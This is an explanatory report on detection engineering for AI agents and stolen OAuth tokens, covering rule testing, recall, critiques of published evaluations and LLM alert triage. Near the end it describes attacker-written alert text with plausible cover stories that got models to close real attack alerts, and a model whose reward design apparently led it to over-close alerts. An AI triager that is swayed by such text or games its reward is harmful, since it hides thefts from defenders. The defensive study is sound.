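Random harmless events are too easy a test, so a rule should also be tested on benign twins, which are harmless activities that resemble the attack. Both behavioural rules that Canale and Soulis tried flagged every behavioural twin. For the data-theft test, a suitable twin is a backup program that lists, counts and exports the same dummy records. If the rule flags both the simulated theft and the backup, the team knows before launch that the rule needs another condition, such as the network address. Canale also planted nightly backups, software launches and emergency repairs in his simulation and labelled each one so that he could trace a false positive to its cause.

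**Silent running.** The rule then runs on live logs and saves its matches without sending them to the analysts' queue. Somebody should still read the matches, because one could be a real incident. Two weeks may be too short. If a finance agent reconciles the accounts on the last working day of each month, a silent run from the 1st to the 14th will miss the reconciliation. The team should decide how many alerts a day it can accept before the run starts, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever number it got.

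**Retesting.** A rule that passed last month can fail after a vendor changes its agent or its logs. If a coding tool renames its permission flag, Elastic's rule will stop matching and raise no error. A rule that uses Google's flow identifiers also needs a test with an older flow, because older flows' log entries lack those identifiers. A team can store its test sequences with the expected results and run them every night, as Canale proposes. It should also regularly send a harmless test event through the live system, because replaying stored records won't show that new records have stopped arriving.

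Retesting continues for as long as a rule is in use. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, studied the histories of 6,859 rules from SigmaHQ and the log-software company Splunk. The detection logic of about 56% of them had changed. Roughly a quarter to a third of the rules went back and forth between catching more and raising fewer false positives, without settling into a final form. Long and Evans used a language model to infer the purpose of each change and had people check its work, so these shares are approximate.

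### Why recall is hard to measure

Replay and silent running can give a good estimate of false positives, because an analyst can examine each match. Recall also depends on the attacks that the rule missed, which are among the events that nobody examined.

Checking a random sample of sessions without alerts doesn't help much in finding the malicious ones a rule missed. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that ten of a million agent sessions a day are malicious, and that the rule catches seven. The other three are among nearly a million sessions without an alert, so an analyst who reviewed 1,000 of those at random would have about a 0.3% chance of finding even one.

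Injecting attacks gives a known number to detect, but it measures recall only for attacks like the injected ones. If a rule catches 20 out of 20, its true recall for that kind of attack could still be as low as 86% (at 95% confidence). For other kinds, it could be far lower. Canale's tuned rules found 85% of attacks from the 16 types he knew about when he tuned them, but only 22% of attacks from ten types he wrote afterwards.

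His exceptions can explain only part of that gap. They reduced recall across all 26 types by nine percentage points. Even if the whole loss fell on the ten later types, and each type had about the same number of attacks, the rules without exceptions would have found about 45% of the later attacks. That is still well below 85%, so most of the gap came from the rules, which nobody had written with the later attacks in mind.

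A team can also check its rules against real attacks it learns about from others, as Cloudflare did with the Drift theft. Each case shows whether a rule fired, but the count leaves out undiscovered thefts. Recall measured in production is therefore usually recall on known attacks, and true recall is likely lower.

### Reading an evaluation: Trackly

Published evaluations can mix up these measures. Haque, Rahman and Sarker (2026), in *Trackly*, present a system that gives each user session points for signs such as a new device or an unusual country. They tested it on synthetic data and report an accuracy of 98.1%, a precision of 97.7% and a false-positive rate of 2.25%. The table below contains their results, with one added column for the planted anomalies that the system missed:

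| Scenario | Planted | Detected | Missed (planted minus detected) | Reported "false positives" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New device | 500 | 492 | 8 | 8 |
| New country | 400 | 397 | 3 | 3 |
| Impossible travel | 300 | 298 | 2 | 2 |
| VPN or proxy | 350 | 332 | 18 | 18 |
| Very rapid actions | 200 | 188 | 12 | 12 |
| Several signs at once | 250 | 248 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,955 | 45 | 45 |

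The last two columns match in every row. A missed anomaly is a false negative, so Haque and colleagues appear to have counted false negatives and called them false positives. They explain the VPN row differently, saying that some of the test data came from legitimate company VPNs. But the number of alerts on legitimate sessions would equal the number of missed anomalies only by coincidence, and the same coincidence would have to occur in the other five rows.

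The summary figures have the same problem. The reported false-positive rate of 2.25% is the share of planted anomalies that the system missed (45 of 2,000). Calculating a real false-positive rate requires the number of normal sessions, which the paper doesn't give. The precision figure also counts the 45 misses as false alerts.

The reported accuracy of 98.1% allows a rough check. If the 45 misses were the only errors, there would be about 2,370 sessions, of which about 370 were normal, and precision would be 100%. If there were also 45 false positives, there would be about 4,740 sessions, of which 2,740 were normal, and the false-positive rate would be about 1.6%. Neither case fits all the published figures.

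It is also unclear what "detected" means in the table. Trackly raises an alert at 0.3 points. A VPN adds 0.1, and a new country and very rapid actions add 0.2 each, so none is enough alone. Yet the table lists 332 of 350 VPN sessions as detected. Either those sessions had other signs, or the table counts every rule match, including those that wouldn't raise an alert.

The table shows that Trackly recognised 97.75% of the synthetic anomalies that Haque and colleagues planted. This mainly checks that the software works, because the anomalies follow the same definitions as the rules. For instance, the test for impossible travel uses journeys faster than 1,000 kilometres an hour, which is exactly the rule's condition. The two misses in that row are therefore puzzling, and the paper doesn't explain them.

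The table doesn't show how many false positives a company would get. The normal row has none, but it gives no session count and describes users who keep to the same device, country and hours, while real employees buy new phones and travel. In a separate seven-day simulation, Trackly marked 312 of 4,826 sessions as suspicious, mostly because of a new device or country. Haque and colleagues don't say how many of those were planted. If nearly all were harmless, the false-positive rate in that simulation was about 6%.

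## Deciding what an alert should set off

Even a well-tested rule sometimes fires on harmless work, so the SOC has to choose a response before it knows whether an alert is right. When the rule about 300 Drive requests fires on the employee's meeting assistant, the SOC has six options, listed here from least to most disruptive:

| Response | What breaks if the alert is wrong | Can the SOC undo it? |
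|---|---|---|
| Record the alert | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Notify the employee | She loses a minute and may ignore later notices | No, but one notice costs little |
| Send the alert to an analyst | The analyst loses perhaps half an hour while other alerts wait | No |
| Restrict the assistant's scopes | Tasks that need the missing scope fail | Yes, though she may have to consent again |
| Revoke the assistant's token | All its work for her stops, including scheduled jobs | Mostly: she can reconnect it, but someone has to rerun the missed jobs |
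| Disable the application for everyone | Every employee's assistant stops at once | Mostly: an administrator can allow it again, but many users may have to reconnect |

The employee often knows whether she asked for an archive summary, so notifying her can resolve the alert with little work. Canale and Soulis chose to show users a notice they must acknowledge rather than to block the agent. But the employee's confirmation doesn't rule out prompt injection, because the assistant may well have found the planted instructions while preparing a summary she requested. If a thief controls her account, he may see an emailed notice before she does, so a phone call is safer.

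To restrict an agent's scopes, the SOC usually has to revoke the grant and ask the employee to approve a narrower one, because the authorization server fixes a token's scopes when it issues the token. Revocation may not take effect immediately, since some services accept an access token until it expires, and no response can recover data that a thief has already copied. Revocation can also interrupt an agent halfway through a job. If the agent had sent 60 of 100 invoices, someone has to find out which customers still need one before restarting the agent.

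### When to revoke a token

Interrupting a harmless agent usually costs far less than letting a thief finish, so the SOC should sometimes revoke a token on weak evidence. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes triage as cost-sensitive for a similar reason: a missed attack and an unnecessary investigation cost different amounts. The threshold for revoking depends on three quantities:

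- *p*, the probability that the activity is misuse
- *D*, the cost of a wrongful interruption
- *L*, the loss that timely action would prevent

If the SOC revokes the token, it pays *D* when the activity was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *D*. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. Revoking is cheaper when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which gives *p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*).

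If *D* is $5,000 and *L* is $500,000, the threshold is 5,000 / 505,000, or about 1%. The SOC should then revoke even if 98 of every 100 such alerts are false. Other invented cases give very different thresholds:

| Action | D | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke one employee's token | $5,000 | $500,000 | 1.0% |
| Revoke it when only a tenth of the loss is still preventable | $5,000 | $50,000 | 9.1% |
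| Revoke the token of the agent that pays suppliers | $200,000 | $500,000 | 28.6% |
| Disable the assistant for 200 employees to stop one theft | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | 66.7% |

If the assistant's vendor had lost all 200 tokens, *L* in the last row could be 200 times higher and the threshold would return to about 1%. But an alert about one employee is weak evidence that the vendor has lost everyone's tokens.

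About 98% of Huntress' alerts on five applications that attackers favour were correct, a rate above every threshold in the table. Only about one in 5,000 of Intezer's AI-related alerts was a real attack, so revoking access after each one would do far more harm than good.

The formula requires a real probability, which few detectors provide. If a detector gives 1,000 alerts a probability of 0.02, about 20 of them should turn out to be misuse. Canale checked this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 otherwise). A perfect detector scores 0, and one that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25. One of his systems for combining weak signals scored 0.24, and a better one scored 0.10. The confidence values output by two commercial language models scored 0.25 and 0.18, and the small models he trained output 0.9 for every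 answer.

A team can calibrate scores against its own past alerts, but checking a low threshold takes many alerts. If 1% of the alerts with a given score are misuse, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none.

The formula also assumes that the cost of each interruption doesn't depend on the others. The example rule from the base-rate calculation had a precision just under 1%, so under the formula, revoking on every alert would almost break even. The company would prevent about $5 million of losses a day and cause about $5 million of disruption by interrupting 1,000 harmless sessions. But employees would soon look for ways around the SOC, such as pasting long-lived keys into local tools that produce no consent event. Each further interruption would then cost more than the last, and the rule would cover less of the activity it was meant to detect. A daily cap on automatic revocations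 limits both this effect and the damage from any mistake in the rule.

### Whether there is time to ask a person

So far the only alternative to revoking has been to do nothing, but the SOC can usually ask an analyst first. Suppose a review costs *R*, and a share *d* of the loss occurs while the SOC waits for the answer. If the analyst is always right, asking first has an expected cost of *R* + *p* × *d* × *L*. Revoking at once is cheaper when

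*p* > (*D* − *R*) / (*D* + *d* × *L*).

With a review at $25 and the other costs as before, the threshold depends heavily on the speed of the theft:

| Share of the loss that occurs during the review | Revoke without asking if p is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 9.0% |
| 1% | 49.8% |

A bulk export like the three-minute one at Cloudflare belongs in the first row. The thief had spent days exploring beforehand, and an alert during that time would belong in the last row, because an analyst could have spent an hour on it with little risk.

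Canale simulated both approaches on 73 attacks. When a person reviewed every alert, the SOC contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. He then let a language model act on alerts. If it called the activity malicious with at least 80% confidence, the system isolated the account, device or service involved. If it called the activity benign, the system closed the alert. A person reviewed the rest. The median time fell to 8.9 minutes and the workload to six reviews a day, but the SOC contained only 17 attacks.

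Two of the 16 automatic actions a day were taken against harmless activity, such as an engineer responding to an outage. The other 14 were correct, and that rate of 88% is well above the thresholds for revoking a token. Attacks whose alerts the model closed probably did more harm than the mistaken actions.

That 88% is higher than a real company should expect, because the simulated one had about 49 attacks a day. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and the system still took two wrongful actions a day, only about 6.5% of its actions would be right. A 6.5% chance of being right would still justify revoking one employee's token, but not disabling an application for 200 people.

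Even 8.9 minutes is too slow to stop a three-minute export. To prevent one, the SOC has to act on an earlier sign, such as a login from a new address, when *p* is likely to be lower. A temporary suspension can help if the service offers one. If half an hour without the assistant costs $500, the threshold for acting falls to 0.1%, and an analyst can use that time to decide whether to revoke the token.

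### Letting software close alerts

Some SOCs also let software decide which alerts people see. Intezer's platform makes two separate decisions about each alert, as Fishbein explains. The verdict states how dangerous the activity looks, and the response determines what happens next. For the roughly 73,000 AI-related alerts in her study, the results were:

| Decision | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
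| Verdict: benign | 79.8% | 58,300 |
| Response: closed automatically | 81.7% | 59,600 |
| Response: flagged for follow-up | 12.9% | 9,400 |
| Response: escalated to an analyst | 5.4% | 3,900 |

The platform closed more alerts than it judged benign, so it must have closed at least 1,400 that it had judged suspicious or malicious. Fishbein doesn't explain why, but a customer's own policy may be one reason.

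These figures describe workload but don't show how often the platform was wrong, because Fishbein doesn't say how many alerts it wrongly closed. At least some alerts on unsafe use never went to an analyst, since unsafe use made up 5.8% of all alerts and the platform escalated only 5.4%. An audit would help, but a small one would leave a lot of doubt. If analysts reread 1,000 randomly chosen closed alerts and found no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or about 180 of the 59,600.

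If a review would catch any misuse in time, closing an alert unread saves money only when the expected loss, *p* × *L*, is less than the cost of the review, *R*. At $25 a review and $500,000 a theft, *p* must be below 0.005%, or one in 20,000, which is about 200 times lower than the threshold for revoking a token. One in 5,000 AI-related alerts at Intezer's customers was a real attack, so the average alert would be worth reading at these prices. However, those attacks were phishing emails, and the typical loss from one may be much less than $500,000.

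*REFINE* (2026) sets a stricter standard for automatic dismissal. It requires a recall of 1, so no reduction in false alarms can justify missing a threat.

### CORTEX

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides triage among several language-model agents. One agent matches the alert to a written procedure, such as the one for unusual logins. Others query logs and user records, and a final agent combines their findings into a verdict and a report. If any procedure calls for action, the alert goes to a person. The researchers used several thousand investigations from real SOCs, treating the recorded outcomes as the correct answers. They compared CORTEX with a single model without tools and one with the same tools.

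| System | F1, alerts that needed action | Harmless alerts escalated | Recall (calculated) | Median time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no tools | 0.61 | 29.8% | 65% | 28 seconds |
| One model with tools | 0.66 | 24.9% | 69% | 45 seconds |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% | 78% | 152 seconds |

Wei and colleagues list recall as a measure but don't report it. The recall column is calculated from their false-positive rate and their two F1 scores, one for alerts that needed action and one for the rest. Their definition of the false-positive rate is unclear and, read literally, would measure missed alerts. The calculation uses the usual definition instead, because all three systems ran on the same test set and only that definition gives the same share of alerts needing action for each system, about 39%.

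CORTEX therefore closed about 22% of the alerts that needed action, and about one in seven of its closures was wrong. If only 1% of alerts needed action, about one closure in 390 would be wrong, but CORTEX would still close 22% of the alerts that needed action.

The written procedures may cause some of these misses. The SharePoint file procedure escalates an alert only if an existing risk score is above 1,000, and it doesn't call for any further evidence. The PowerShell procedure escalates malicious code only if an administrator ran it. In one worked example, CORTEX closes an alert about an outside guest in the finance group because the guest has no administrator rights, although someone stealing invoices wouldn't need them.

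### From Noise to Signal

In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) tested whether small language models could recognise suspicious logins that standard tools miss. They generated hundreds of login events on a test network and condensed them into 75 short descriptions, 51 of them anomalous and 24 normal. One describes several failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address. They gave the models these descriptions and a list of seven signs of suspicious behaviour. They compared the models with Wazuh, which applies fixed rules, and OpenSearch's anomaly detector, which looks for statistical changes.

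| Detector | Anomalies found (of 51) | Normal scenarios flagged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16 | 0 |
| Wazuh | 16 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 13 | 0 |

The comparison gave the models an advantage. Wazuh and OpenSearch worked from log events, while the models received descriptions in which a person had already connected those events, which is often the hardest part of an investigation. Henshaw and Karmakar accept that the seven hints may also have helped. Anomalies also outnumbered normal scenarios two to one. If only 1% of logins were anomalous and Llama's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 96% to about 10%.

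The study counts missed anomalies, but the models weren't given alerts to triage or close. It provides evidence only about detecting anomalous logins.

GPT-OSS returned a usable answer for 22 of the 75 scenarios. The results table counts 24 of its results on normal scenarios as correct, but 19 of those were unusable answers, counted as correct because the model raised no alarm. A triage system that treated an unusable answer as "benign" would close those alerts, so unusable answers should go to an analyst.

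### How often models close real attacks

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) measured how often GPT-4.1 wrongly closed alerts in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed recorded network activity that produced 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, and let the model search the logs before deciding on each. The model dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts with each of five common ways of organising the investigation.

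The model often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, though an empty result may only mean that it searched for the wrong thing. With one method, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records and 30.3% when at least one search found something. Asking the model to review its own decisions made the results worse. With one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

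Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent required stronger evidence to close an alert than the other methods did. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

The benchmark has a weakness, though, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have produced no false positives and missed five attack alerts, while AIDA missed seven. AIDA may do worse when the same rule fires on both attacks and ordinary work, as most rules for AI agents do.

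Canale counted whole attacks instead of alerts. Gemini 4 closed about 90% of the false positives it received, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found. A smaller Gemini model closed every alert for 17.

Training can make a model close too many alerts. Canale rewarded a small model with 1 point for closing a false positive and none for sending it to review. For a real attack, the model lost 1 point for closing the alert and gained 0.5 for sending it to review. If *p* is the probability that an alert is a real attack, closing earns 1 − 2*p* on average and reviewing earns 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 40%. The costs above would put that limit at 0.005%. After this training, the model closed between 43% and 86% of alerts on attack types it had never seen, up from 36%. Canale regards the reward as a possible cause but has not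 proved it.

### When the attacker writes part of the alert

A triager has to read text that an attacker may have chosen, such as an application's name, a user-agent string, a file name or an email subject. In Canale's tests, crude commands to the model rarely worked, but plausible cover stories, such as a reference to approved maintenance, worked better.

He let a simulated attacker rewrite the text after each verdict. The smaller Gemini model had closed 19 of 46 attacks without the text, and the attacker got it to close 56% of the rest within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed four of 28 without the text and 17% of the rest within four attempts. A real attacker would rarely see the verdict, but might guess it from whether their access continued. Most attempts also backfired, leading the model to classify the activity as malicious.

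Telling a model to treat log text as data offers little protection against a false explanation, which can mislead the model without containing any instructions. Checking the explanation against a record that the attacker can't write to is safer. For example, if an application's name mentions a maintenance ticket, the system can look up the ticket and check that it covers the application's client ID.

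### Should software close alerts on its own?

The main argument for automatic closure is that people can't read every alert, and an unread alert gives no protection. At ten minutes each, Intezer's 73,000 AI-related alerts would take about 12,000 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work, and they were a tiny fraction of all its alerts.

Fishbein recommends tuning the noisiest rules first, which would reduce the need for automatic closure. But the exceptions added during tuning also hide attacks, often for years, whereas a model can at least examine the evidence for each alert. An analyst can read an exception and see exactly what it hides, though, while a model's decisions are harder to predict and may change when the vendor updates it.

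The strongest reason for caution in closing alerts is that few people learn when an alert was closed by mistake. An employee whose token is wrongly revoked may complain within minutes, but if the SOC closes an alert on a real theft, no one knows until someone discovers the theft another way. A team that adjusts its system in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it more permissive.

Supporters can answer that random audits and planted attacks reveal some of these mistakes, and that wrongly closing one alert doesn't always hide an attack. In Canale's complete system, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks still had another alert open. This is less reassuring for stolen OAuth tokens, because a theft that appears in only one service's log may raise only one alert.

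People make mistakes too, and none of these tests compares a model with analysts on the same alerts. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts in simulated investigations were 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurate with an AI assistant from Dropzone AI. That supports letting software gather the evidence while a person decides, but someone still has to open each alert.

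A reasonable compromise is to limit which alerts the model may close. A SOC could let it close an alert on the nightly indexing agent if the client ID, folders and hours all match an approved job, but not merely because a search found nothing. Canale's system sent high-risk alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only if its confidence was at least 90%. In three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25 and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three later periods with the same settings, it hid four attacks.
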